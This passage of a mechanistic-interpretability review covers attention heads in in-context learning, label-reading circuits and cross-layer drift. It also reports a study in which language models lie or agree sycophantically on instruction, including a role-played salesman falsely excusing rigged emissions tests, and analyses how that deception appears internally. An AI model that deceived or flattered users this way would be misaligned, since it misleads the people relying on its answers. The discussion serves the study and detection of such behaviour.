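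*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested a simpler description of the curve, a helix made of one circle and a straight line. Removing the helix's three dimensions at layer 5 had little effect on line breaking within the usual range of widths, so the model must be able to use other information there, but it increased the error for wider lines. A curve can look like a helix in a plot even if the model depends mostly on the curve's other dimensions, so to show that a head rotates the count, we need to check which dimensions its QK circuit reads.

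## In learning from examples, do attention heads rotate the state towards the right label?

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A prompt might contain the lines "The plot dragged. Sentiment: negative" and "A lovely film. Sentiment: positive", then end with "I enjoyed every minute. Sentiment:". The model should answer "positive".

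To label a text from examples, the model has to recognise that the answer is one of two labels and learn which label goes with which kind of text. Yang and colleagues argue that different attention heads do these two jobs. In their account, task-recognition heads align the state with the task subspace, the subspace spanned by the labels' unembedding rows, and task-learning heads rotate the state within it towards the right label.

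### Two scores for a head

Let $a$ be a head's output at the last position, $P$ the projection onto the task subspace, $Y$ the set of labels and $y$ the right one. The two scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{1}{\lVert Pa \rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{|Y|-1}\sum_{y' \ne y} a \cdot (u_y - u_{y'}).$$

The recognition score measures how much a head writes into the task subspace, regardless of which label that output promotes. The learning score measures how closely the direction of that part of the output matches the direction from the wrong labels to the right one. Because the learning score is divided by $\lVert Pa \rVert$, it doesn't depend on the size of that part, so a head that writes almost nothing into the subspace can still get the top learning score.

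For example, a state's three coordinates might be support for "positive", support for "negative" and something unrelated. The state (1, 2, 4) favours "negative" and is at 61 degrees to the plane of the two labels. The table shows how three invented head outputs would change this state when "positive" is the correct label.

| Head output | Recognition score | Learning score | New state | Angle to the label plane | Turn within the plane |
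|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | 4.24 | 0 | (4, 5, 4) | 32° | 12° |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 | (2, 1, 4) | 61° | 37° |
| (3, 1, 0) | 3.16 | 0.63 | (4, 3, 4) | 39° | 27° |

The output (3, 3, 0) matches the description of a task-recognition head because it brings the state closer to the plane and leaves "negative" ahead. The output (1, −1, 0) matches that of a task-learning head because it puts "positive" ahead without bringing the state closer to the plane. The output (3, 1, 0) does some of both.

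A simpler ranking, by how much each head raises the right label's logit, also gives high scores to heads that raise every label's logit. When Yang and colleagues ranked heads this way, most of the top heads were task-recognition heads, and removing them did not reduce the model's accuracy to chance among the labels.

### What happens when the heads are missing

Yang and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets, with eight examples in each prompt. They scored the heads on 50 prompts per dataset and took the top 3% for each job. In Llama 3 8B, their main model, that is about 30 of 1,024 heads.

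Removing the task-recognition heads from Llama 3 8B cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing the task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a valid label, but more often the wrong one. Guessing among the valid labels would be right about 40% of the time on these datasets.

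They then changed the prompts so that only one of the two jobs remained possible. Scrambling the letters of each example's text left the labels intact but gave the model no text-to-label mapping to learn. Removing the task-learning heads now made little difference, while removing the task-recognition heads was as harmful as before.

In another version, they kept the texts but replaced "negative" with 0 and "positive" with 1. The task-recognition heads now hardly mattered, so other components must have recognised the numbers as labels. The task-learning heads mattered as much as they had with the original labels. This is surprising if they push the state from "negative" towards "positive", because that push would not favour 1 over 0.

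Task-recognition heads also attend more to the labels in the examples, while task-learning heads attend more to the text that needs a label. The task-learning heads come earlier, at layer 17 of 32 on average in Llama 3 8B, compared with layer 26 for task recognition. The logits develop in the same order. The right label overtakes the wrong one after a few layers, when many unrelated tokens still score higher than both, and the labels overtake those tokens only much later. This order seems backwards, since one might expect a model to identify the possible labels before choosing between them.

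The task-recognition heads overlap with induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy the token that followed. In the sentiment prompt, an induction head at the last colon attends to the labels that followed the earlier colons. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% of heads by recognition score but only the top 50% by learning score. Removing induction heads also made the model stop answering with valid labels. An induction head could therefore greatly affect accuracy without helping the model choose between the labels.

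### Task vectors

Researchers can also add the heads' outputs to a prompt that has no examples. A vector that makes the model do the task this way is called a task vector, or a function vector if it comes from the outputs of selected heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the heads with the largest effects attend most to the labels in the examples, though only some act as induction heads on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats function vector heads and induction heads as distinct but correlated.

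Yang and colleagues averaged each selected head's output over 50 prompts with examples, summed the averages into a vector, and added it to the last token's state halfway through the model. The vector from task-recognition heads raised accuracy on prompts without examples to about the level reached with examples. The vector from task-learning heads helped much less, and Yang and colleagues say in their conference slides that it had no effect on classification. But in the two Qwen models, the two vectors worked equally well.

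The success of the task-recognition vector suggests that, even without examples, the model often scores the right label above the other labels but scores some unrelated token higher still. Raising the scores of all the labels is then enough to produce the right answer.

The weak result for task-learning heads is harder to interpret because the test averages each head's output over prompts. If such a head writes (1, −1, 0) for a favourable text and (−1, 1, 0) for an unfavourable one, its average over a balanced set of prompts is zero. The average would then fail as a task vector even if the head worked perfectly on every prompt. A fairer test would be to add the head's output from a single prompt and check whether that prompt's label appears.

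The result reversed on free-form generation. The prompts asked for a positive or negative film review of at most 30 words, and a language model rated the output from 0 to 10. The task-learning vector improved the ratings most, and also did so on book reviews with a wider range of sentiments. Yang and colleagues explain that a review has no fixed set of labels to recognise, so success depends more on the mapping from instruction to text.

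But the instruction already states which sentiment the review should have, and the ratings also depended on whether the text was a review at all. In one sample, the model without examples produced a list of questions about the purpose of the review, while with the task-learning vector it wrote that the film was very entertaining. At least in this sample, the vector helped the model recognise what kind of text to write, so the two groups are less clearly divided than you would expect from their names. In Yi-34B, ratings were lower with added vectors than for the unmodified model.

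A single vector at one position may also fail to capture much of the examples' effect. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that intervening at a single position did not transfer the identity of a task, and concludes that this information is spread over several positions.

### Is this a rotation?

The most direct evidence for rotation is that the task-learning heads' outputs, once projected onto the task subspace, point from the wrong labels towards the right one. Yang and colleagues measure this with a cosine, which equals the learning score divided by the length of the average difference between the right label's unembedding row and the wrong labels' rows. Because they chose the heads with the highest learning scores, a high cosine was almost guaranteed.

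They also found that, in each layer, the direction of the top heads' outputs correlates with the direction in which the whole layer moves the state. This is also weak evidence, because the heads' outputs are part of that movement.

The removal experiments depend less on how the heads were chosen, because they measure the model's answers. Still, removing the heads that write most into the label directions will lower the labels' logits unless other components compensate. The result for task-learning heads is more informative, because their score ignores the size of a head's output and so didn't guarantee that removing them would have a noticeable effect. The scrambled texts, the number labels and the attention patterns are the least circular evidence, since none of them was used to choose the heads. These results support the view that the two groups of heads do different jobs, but they don't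 show that the state rotates.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, avoids the problem by using patching to assign roles to heads on one set of prompts, then testing those roles on 500 new prompts. The task was to infer a rule from four examples, such as answering A when two numbers add up to more than 7. Some heads, called writers, supported the right label, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

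In Pythia-410M, removing the writers lowered the right label's lead by 0.25 nats on one task, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. (A lead of one nat in log-probability makes a label about 2.7 times as likely as its rival.) These small models did the task poorly, and accuracy in this case was only 54.6%. Still, the result shows that heads which respond to the examples can push the state towards or away from the right label, and that their combined effect is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

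To tell a push from a rotation, an experimenter would have to switch the state's earlier preference and check whether the head's output changes to match. Yang and colleagues did not run this test.

Four of their seven datasets have only two labels, so the task subspace is a plane, and rotating the state in it means changing the difference in support between the labels relative to the support they share. A task-recognition head can also do this by adding equal support for both labels. In the table, adding (3, 3, 0) turned the label part by 12 degrees.

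The mathematics of attention also makes it possible to say exactly what examples do to a single head's output. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that

$$a = w\,a' + b ,$$

where $a'$ is what the head would write if it could not attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of its attention that stays off them, and $b$ is what it copies from them. The examples therefore shrink one vector and add another. If $a'$ is (1, 2) in the label plane, $w$ is 0.6 and $b$ is (1.4, −0.2), the output becomes (2, 1), which looks exactly like a rotation by 37 degrees. But $w$ is a single number and can't turn anything, so the whole turn comes from what the head copied.

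The identity holds for any attention head, so it can't show which heads matter. But it suggests a better way to replace the examples than adding a fixed vector. Xiong and colleagues averaged $w$ and $b$ over several queries and applied them in prompts without examples. Across four models and eight tasks, this worked better overall than earlier methods, most of which only add a vector.

### Looking up the label of a similar example

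If the rotation comes from copied material, we need to know what the heads copy and how they select it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces this in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts often used invented labels. For instance, "foo" might follow sentences about pleasant evenings and "bar" might follow complaints. The model can't have memorised what these labels mean, so it has to get the mapping from the prompt.

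In Qwen3-4B, the process works roughly as follows.

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence, such as "complaint", into the state at the label that follows it. That state now holds both the class and the label.
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads write the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, use this class in their queries. They attend to labels whose stored class matches and copy those labels.
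4. Later heads and MLP layers turn most of what the readers copied into logits.

Patching distinguishes the effect of the stored class from that of the stored label. When the researchers swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, this affected the answer through the values that reader heads take from the label positions. When they changed the class of one example's sentence but kept its label, this affected the answer through the keys. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length made almost no difference.

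The readers' attention follows from the softmax. Suppose a prompt has $N$ examples, of which $n$ match the new sentence. If every matching label has an attention score of $L$ and every other label a score of 0, the share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels is

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + r},$$

where $r$ stands for everything else in the prompt, including the first token, which absorbs attention that a head doesn't use elsewhere. With invented values of $L = 2$ and $r = 30$, six matching examples out of twelve would receive 55% of the attention, and one out of two would receive 19%.

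Gao and Gao fitted these constants separately for each head on prompts with twelve examples. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen. On prompts with only one example per class, which they had not used for fitting, the formula predicted the attention with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The formula failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where the median errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13 and it overestimated the attention for more than 90% of heads. With the invented constants, nine matching examples out of eighteen should receive 63% of the attention, up from 55%. But the real heads seem to give matching labels a nearly fixed share of their attention, regardless of how many there are. One reader gave them 18% when there were six and 19% when there were nine. It is unknown why this share stays nearly fixed. The formula therefore describes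 how these heads divide their attention only on prompts no longer than those it was fitted on.

Another signal controls whether the readers attend to the labels. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, and 96% with six. When no label in the prompt repeats, the readers attend mostly to the first token and copy nothing useful. A single direction in the state at the end of the prompt normally indicates a repeated label, without favouring either label. Adding this direction drew the readers' attention back towards the matching labels.

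### Can many readers add up to a rotation?

No head in Qwen added more than 0.2 nats directly to the right label's lead. A lead of 1.3 nats, which makes the right label 3.7 times as likely as the other, would need at least seven heads. When the researchers replaced the new sentence with one of the other class, the lead changed by 1.33 nats. Each head could change the lead by at most 0.4 nats, by going from adding 0.2 to subtracting 0.2, so this change needs at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads supplied half of the change and 46 supplied 80%.

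The sum of many such small contributions could easily look like a rotation. Suppose each of twenty reader heads gives some attention to both labels but more to the matching one, and adds (0.15, 0.05, 0) to the state. Together they add (3, 1, 0), the last output in the table. This turns the label part 27 degrees towards the right label and brings the whole state closer to the label plane. Measurements of the states alone would show both alignment and rotation, although every head had only copied labels.

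When the labels are invented, no fixed rotation in the weights could produce the right answer, because the correct label for a complaint may be "bar" in one prompt and "foo" in another. The direction of the rotation has to come from the examples, so "reading out" describes the readers better than "rotating".

The readers' direct outputs explain only part of the model's answer. When the new sentence changed class, the readers' layers accounted directly for only 0.36 of the 1.33 nats. The heads in the last six layers added 1.12, and the final MLP layers subtracted 0.25. In another experiment, Gao and Gao patched in the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite classes, which accounted for about 60% of the difference between the two prompts. Only about a third of that effect reached the logits directly, and the rest passed through later heads and MLP layers. In Llama, by contrast,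 the readers' effect did not depend on these later components.

The readers aren't interchangeable either. Removing seventeen of the twenty lowered the lead by 0.89 nats on one set of prompts. Quadrupling the strength of the remaining three recovered only about half of the loss, and making them eight times as strong did more harm. The other readers must therefore supply something that these three lack.

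About two dozen other heads push the state away from whichever label came last in the prompt. Removing them raised the right label's average lead by 1.39 nats but also biased the model towards the most recent label. The readers, the later heads that reinforce them and the heads that oppose them together determine the state's final direction.

It is also unclear whether the task-learning heads are readers. They attend mostly to the new text, not to the example labels, so they are more like the two heads in Qwen that write the new sentence's class. Patching those two heads from a prompt with a sentence of the other class changed the right label's lead by 0.53 nats, but by only 0.04 nats when the researchers held the queries of all later heads fixed. The two heads therefore count as redirecting under the definitions used for multiple-choice circuits.

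If the task-learning heads work in the same way, that would explain why they still mattered when the labels were 0 and 1. A head that marks a text as favourable can direct a later head's attention to whatever label followed the favourable examples. With the original labels, the same signal might also point towards the word "positive", because the two are related in meaning, and this would give the head a high learning score. Removing the task-learning heads while holding later attention fixed would test this. If the model's accuracy barely fell, the heads' apparent rotation would be mostly a side effect of redirecting later attention.

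Another difficulty is that a head may respond to the ordinary meanings of the labels rather than to the examples. Gao and Gao compared prompts that used ordinary words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", with prompts that exchanged the two words. In Qwen, the right label led by 5.40 nats with the ordinary labels and by 0.35 with the exchanged ones. Half the sum of these leads, 2.87 nats, is the effect of the examples, and half the difference, 2.52 nats, is the effect of the words' meanings. A head that pushes a favourable text towards "positive" could contribute to either effect. When Yang and colleagues exchanged the labels, removing the task-learning heads raised accuracy. The heads had therefore been pushing the model away from the answer that counted as right, but this result alone does not show whether they followed the examples or the ordinary meanings.

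### Looking up an example or recognising a known task

Transformers can also learn from a prompt in ways other than reading labels from similar examples. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of $K$ random rules, which gave the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one. The networks developed two quite different circuits for the task.

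One is a statistical version of an induction head. It finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages the symbols that followed. This works for rules that the network never saw in training, because all the information comes from the sequence.

The other circuit identifies which of the training rules produced the sequence and retrieves that rule from the network's weights. It uses a learned function $g$ to turn every neighbouring pair of symbols into a vector, averages these vectors, and passes the average $v$ to an MLP layer together with the current symbol $s_n$:

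$$v = \frac{g(s_0, s_1) + g(s_1, s_2) + \dots + g(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = F(s_n, v).$$

Here $F$ is the function that the MLP layer computes and $v$ is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues replaced $v$ with the task vector from a sequence with a different rule, the network predicted according to that other rule. They call this toy circuit a "task recognition head". It identifies a complete mapping from symbols to predictions, unlike the task-recognition heads in language models, which raise the scores of a set of labels.

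The same task vector favours different answers depending on the current symbol, so it doesn't push the state towards one fixed answer. In this respect it is more like an operation on the state than the readers' copying is. But the function that the MLP layer has learned need not be a rotation, and the experiment gives no evidence that it is one.

Which circuit develops depends on how varied the training data are. With fewer than about 94 rules, the networks memorised them. With more, they first formed the induction circuit. Up to an estimated 7,000 rules, they would eventually switch to memorising with enough training. The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit forms faster, since slowing the formation of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold without any change to the network's design. However, pooling doesn't always mean memorising. A simplified network with only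 the pooling circuit could also handle new rules if its task vector was large enough and its training varied enough.

A language model given a sentiment prompt could use either approach. Many texts in its training data pair favourable descriptions with the word "positive", so a few examples may only need to indicate which familiar task this is. If the labels are "foo" and "bar", the model has no stored mapping and must look up the labels in the examples. Repeating the tests of task-learning heads with invented labels, and selecting the heads again on those prompts, would show whether the same heads are involved in both approaches.

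## When a model is told to lie, does it rotate its representation of truth?

An instruction can reverse a model's answer without any examples. Asked whether "Antananarivo is a name of a country" is true or false, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "False", but it answers "True" when told to lie. The model may have reversed its representation of truth, or it may have kept that representation and computed the opposite answer alongside it.

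In *Representations in Motion*, Yang and colleagues (not the group that studied task-learning heads) favour the first explanation. They propose that the model retrieves the fact and then gradually rotates its representation of truth to follow the instruction.

### From parallel to nearly opposite

The researchers recorded the state at one token position for many true and false statements. At each layer they computed the factuality direction, the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones:

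$$d_\ell = \bar x_\ell^{\,\text{true}} - \bar x_\ell^{\,\text{false}} .$$

They found one direction this way under an honest instruction and another under an instruction to lie, then computed the cosine between the two. They used 156 wordings of the lying instruction, such as "Give answers that oppose what is true", and kept only the trials in which the model followed the instruction.

In the earliest layers of Llama, the states under the two instructions largely overlapped. True and false statements then separated into two clusters, and the honest and lying directions were roughly parallel. From about layer 9 of 32, the cosine between these directions fell until they were orthogonal and, in later layers, nearly opposite. The pattern held for most wordings. The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The results for Olmo were noisier because it often failed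 to lie.

The researchers ran the same analysis on three other tasks. In the sycophancy task, the system prompt told the model to agree with the user, who always stated a wrong opinion. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob faced each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model had to say which side the plant was on for Bob. The direction in this task separated left from right instead of true from false. The last task was a control, in which the researchers compared statements the model reliably judged correctly with statements it reliably got wrong. Nothing told the model to change its answer, so they expected no rotation.

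They summarised each prompt by the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The drop can range from 0 to 2. To test whether the drop could arise by chance, they shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and recomputed it each time.

| Task | Number of prompts | Average drop in cosine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
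| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.16 | 0.632 |
| Wrong answers without an instruction | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The evidence is strong for lying and for spatial perspective. A drop of 1.45 from a cosine of 1 gives −0.45, which is an angle of about 117 degrees, so the average prompt moves the directions well past orthogonal but not necessarily close to opposite.

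The sycophancy result is much weaker than the similar plots suggest, because shuffling the labels produced a drop at least as large about 63% of the time. The measure picks the most extreme pair of layers, so even arbitrary groups of statements can score well above zero. The control's drop, however, was significant under the same test. Yang and colleagues put little weight on the control's cosines, because its true and false statements were harder to separate and formed curved shapes that no single direction describes. Their plots for the control also show no consistent change from parallel to opposite. Still, a significant drop alone doesn't show that a model is deliberately transforming something it knows.

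### Heads that change the answer and the angle together

To look for a cause, the researchers ran the model on honest prompts and replaced a head's output with its average output from lying runs. They measured how far this moved the logits of "True" and "False", and how much of the lying run's drop in cosine appeared in the patched run. Most heads had little effect on the answer, and the few that mattered were mainly in layers 13 to 15.

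Patching a handful of the strongest heads together recovered most of the effect on the answer, and the drop in cosine grew along with it. Patching the same number of random heads barely changed either. The introduction to *Representations in Motion* calls this evidence of a causal link between the rotation and the behaviour, but after reporting the experiment, Yang and colleagues conclude only that the rotation and the behaviour seem to have a common cause.

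The weaker conclusion is right, because late in the model the state has to contain the answer the model is about to give. A patch that reverses the answer will therefore also change the late difference between true and false statements, whether or not that difference influences the answer.

If the average used in the patch covers both true and false statements, every statement receives the same vector. The patch can then directly change the factuality direction only by removing whatever difference the head normally writes between true and false statements, so later components must respond to the vector and produce the reversal. The heads therefore seem to pass on the instruction to lie rather than a reversed truth value. They also can't account for the start of the change, since the cosine begins to fall several layers before them.

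### The same angles without a rotation

Adding two signals can produce the same sequence of angles. The calculation below uses invented numbers and is not from *Representations in Motion*.

Suppose that the state has one direction for whether the statement is true and another, at right angles to it, for whether the model will answer "True". Let the weights of these two signals be $\tau$ and $\beta$. Under the honest instruction, a true statement scores higher than a false one on both. Under the lying instruction, it still scores higher on truth but lower on the answer. The two factuality directions are then

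$$d_{\text{honest}} = (\tau, \beta), \qquad d_{\text{lying}} = (\tau, -\beta),$$

and the cosine between them is

$$\cos = \frac{\tau^2 - \beta^2}{\tau^2 + \beta^2} .$$

| Depth | Honest direction | Lying direction | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0° |
| Middle | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 90° |
| Late | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) | −0.88 | 152° |

The directions go from parallel to orthogonal to nearly opposite without any rotation. The truth signal keeps its direction and sign throughout, while the model adds a growing answer signal beside it. The truth signal doesn't have to shrink for this to happen, because late weights of (1, 4) give the same cosine of −0.88.

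This account keeps the two stages that Yang and colleagues describe, since the model still has to retrieve the fact before it can prepare a lie. It differs on what happens to the fact afterwards. A late layer that reads the old truth direction will mistake true statements for false ones if the representation of truth has rotated, but will still read them correctly if the model has instead added an answer.

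The published measurements can't distinguish between the two accounts, because a statement's truth determines the model's answer under each instruction. Once the researchers had removed the failed trials, every true statement got the answer "True" under the honest instruction and "False" under the lying one. A classifier that seems to detect truth in the lying runs might be detecting the answer and reversing it. The other tasks have the same problem. The user's opinion is always wrong in the sycophancy task, so a model that agrees with the user contradicts the facts, and in the task with Alice and Bob, a plant on Alice's left is on Bob's right.

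The control is also compatible with the additive account. When the model gets a statement wrong, its answer is the reverse of the truth, as in a lie, so the answer signal should differ between known and unknown statements. But the model has little or no knowledge of the unknown statements to produce the parallel directions in the early layers, so the cosine would have less room to fall.

Failed lies, where the model is told to lie but gives the true answer, partly test whether the reversal comes from the answer signal. If it does, these trials should show almost no drop. The average drop was 1.03, compared with 1.45 for successful lies, so it was smaller, as predicted, but far from zero. This is weak evidence against either account, because it comes from only six prompts and a measure that picks extremes will be high when the averages are noisy.

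The researchers' analysis of single trials fits a sum of signals somewhat better than a rotation. They followed each trial along three directions: true versus false, honest versus lying instruction, and successful versus failed lie. Failed lies resembled successful lies along the instruction direction, but resembled honest answers along the success direction, so the state held the instruction and its outcome separately. A classifier using these three measurements across the layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, and with 77% on wordings it hadn't seen, compared with 33% by chance.

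A similar pattern appeared when nobody told the model to lie. In one prompt, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman who must make the company sound appealing. When a customer asked whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident, the model said it was. The honest and dishonest factuality directions again moved apart across the layers. A classifier trained on explicit lies reached 68% accuracy on these scenarios, and one trained on the scenarios reached 76% on explicit lies, so the signals partly generalise. But a salesman's false answer also reverses the truth, so these trials can't show which account is correct.

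### An experiment that would decide

To separate truth from the answer, an experimenter could change the question while keeping the model honest:

1. Ask half of the time whether a statement is true and half of the time whether it is false, with "yes" or "no" as the answer. A true statement now gets "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second.
2. At each layer, compute the factuality direction for both questions. Their average cancels the answer signal and leaves the truth signal. Half their difference gives the answer signal.
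3. Ask the same questions with an instruction to lie, and measure the states along the truth direction from step 2.

If lying rotates the representation of truth past a right angle, true statements should score lower than false ones in late layers. If the model only adds a different answer, true statements should still score higher. The average in step 2 might be close to zero in late layers, which would mean the model no longer has a separate truth signal there, even when it is honest.

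Patching could then show which signals the model uses. In a late layer of one lying run, the experimenter would replace only the truth signal with its value from a false statement. In another run, they would replace only the answer signal. On the additive account, replacing the answer signal should change the reply, while replacing the truth signal should change it only if later components still use that signal.

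A test that needs no new data would compare the late directions with the early truth direction. With the weights in the table, the late honest and lying directions are both 76 degrees from the early one, on opposite sides. If only lying causes a rotation, the honest direction should stay close to the early one and the lying direction should move by 152 degrees. But this comparison works only if a direction means the same thing in early and late layers.

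### Do the layers use different coordinates?

A change of coordinates shared by the whole residual stream leaves the model's computation unchanged. Drift would instead mean that each layer represents the same concepts along somewhat different directions from the layer before. Drift can't directly explain the lying result, because Yang and colleagues compared the honest and lying directions within the same layer, and rotating both in the same way doesn't change the angle between them.

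For several years, the best-known evidence for drift came from the tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. The logit lens often gives poor predictions in early and middle layers, so the tuned lens first passes the state through a translator trained separately for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. These translators recover much more than the logit lens does, which suggested that intermediate layers represent predictions in their own coordinates.

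But a translator can learn more than a change of coordinates. Suppose a middle layer represents "corn", and later layers usually respond by adding support for "yellow". The translator will learn to turn "corn" into "yellow", even though each direction keeps the same meaning at every depth. The logit lens can also fail because a concept lies in a fixed direction that the unembedding doesn't read. So needing a translator is weak evidence of drift.

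### A shared turn of 29 degrees

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured the movement between layers more directly. He trained nine 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 Small, differing only in their random seeds, and analysed the five usable ones. For each pair of neighbouring layers, he took about 250,000 states and fitted the rotation that best mapped the first layer's states onto the second's. He then applied this rotation to concept directions that he had not used in the fit.

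The rotation predicted the concepts' directions in the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming they had not moved. On average, the concepts rotated together by about 29 degrees per layer. The rotation hardly depended on the input, since a single rotation per pair of layers kept 98–99% of the agreement on different text.

Components can only add to the stream, so this turn has to come from addition. If a layer's combined output is roughly a matrix $A$ times the state $x$, the new state is

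$$x' \approx (I + A)\,x .$$

In two dimensions, suppose that the layer adds (0, 0.55) to the state (1, 0) and (−0.55, 0) to the state (0, 1). Every state then turns by 29 degrees and grows by 14%. A symmetric $A$ would instead stretch the states along fixed directions, with no shared turn. Oskin found that the matrices in his models were almost as far from symmetric as random ones, with 68% of their energy in the part that causes turning, compared with 71% for a random matrix. The drift may therefore be what almost any layer would produce and have no particular use in the computation.

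In the same models, Oskin fitted a rotation to the change in states across layers 8 to 11, where most predictions emerged. The rotation captured only 38% of the change, and 64% of the resulting state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. The states also became 1.74 times as long, and a rotation can't change length. To test this method, he inserted a real rotation between two layers, and it recovered the rotation perfectly. These were small models predicting the next word of ordinary text, so the result doesn't settle how Llama lies. It does make the additive account more plausible, because it shows a model adding its answer to the earlier content instead of rotating that content into the answer.

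Oskin also suggests why intermediate content stays away from the directions that the unembedding reads. Attention averages information from many positions, and if that information were already in the form of word predictions, the averaging would blur them. When he rotated the heads' values 10 degrees towards those directions, the loss rose 64 times as much as after a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own value instead of averaging, the two rotations raised the loss about equally. Avoiding this blurring can therefore make a concept invisible to the logit lens, whether or not its direction drifts.

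### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Shone and Dunlap's method relies on each MLP neuron having one fixed output vector, which the neuron multiplies by its current activation and adds to the residual stream. To see which words the vector favours, they used the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the same tool Murphy and Brostow used to compare models. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test their effects there.

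One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds support for "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. If the layers share a basis, a vector that favours "John" in layer 28 should also favour it in layer 20, but if every layer has its own coordinates, the vector should mean something else there, or nothing.

A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as directions trained for steering. This is the expected result if the vectors have stable meanings, though steering at a well-chosen layer could also work without a shared basis.

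### Do the two findings conflict?

The findings of Oskin and of Shone and Dunlap conflict only if a concept loses its original direction as it drifts. Suppose a concept starts as (1, 0), and the next layer responds by adding (0, 0.55). The concept's average representation is now (1, 0.55), which has turned by 29 degrees. But the original (1, 0) is still there, so a later component that reads the first coordinate receives the same value as before. Oskin would measure a turn, while Shone and Dunlap would find that the original vector had kept its meaning.

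This can continue for many layers. If each turn goes towards a fresh direction, the cosine with the original vector after six layers is

$$(\cos 29^\circ)^6 \approx 0.45 ,$$

or an angle of 63 degrees. In a space with 768 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so the original signal would still stand out clearly.

A stronger form of drift, in which each layer reads concepts only in its own rotated coordinates, would contradict the fixed basis. A neuron's output would then lose its meaning when moved a few layers away. The residual stream makes this unlikely because it carries whatever a component writes to all later layers unchanged. A layer that read truth along a new direction would miss what earlier layers wrote about it, unless something in between rewrote the signal. Shone and Dunlap's experiment bears more directly on this question than Oskin's,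 since it tests what a vector does and not just where the average state points.

The difference could also come from the models, since Oskin's have about 125 million parameters and were trained on 8.9 billion tokens of text, while Llama has 8 billion parameters and had far more training. To compare the two findings in one model, a researcher could move each neuron's output to another layer twice, once unchanged and once after applying the rotation fitted between the two layers. If the unchanged output keeps its effect better, the layers share a basis for reading and writing, but if the rotated output does, the coordinates have changed between the layers.

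Separate models also use different coordinates, which is less surprising. Oskin found that two of his models, trained from different seeds, held their concepts in directions about 90 degrees apart. He could also choose a model's basis before training without harming its performance. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Plato's Key* that one language model can use another's states after a rotation and a single change of scale. They replaced the state at "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is" with another model's converted state for "France", and the answer became "Paris". Such swaps worked in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the model itself. A model's basis thus seems largely arbitrary, but its layers have to share one closely enough for later layers to use the output of earlier ones.

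Training may partly constrain which basis the layers use. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that individual coordinates have special significance in practice, although nothing in the transformer's mathematics favors them. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training method that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Adam might therefore encourage the layers to share a basis, but information can line up with single coordinates even if a given concept moves to a different coordinate from one layer to the next.

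A roughly fixed basis would make the less demanding test usable in the lying experiment, but the shared rotation that Oskin measured could still distort the result. After several layers, even the honest direction might be far from where it started because every concept had moved. An experimenter could estimate this movement from ordinary text, undo it, and then check whether only the lying direction had turned away from the early truth direction or whether the honest and lying directions had both moved towards opposite answers.

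## Does a component keep its role outside the task on which it was named?

Researchers assigned nearly all the roles described so far using prompts written for a single task. Patching on such prompts shows what a head does while the model picks an option or predicts which name comes next. But the head also runs on all other text the model processes, where it may do the same job, a different one or nothing useful. McDougall and colleagues' study of copy suppression was an exception because they measured their head's behaviour on ordinary web text.

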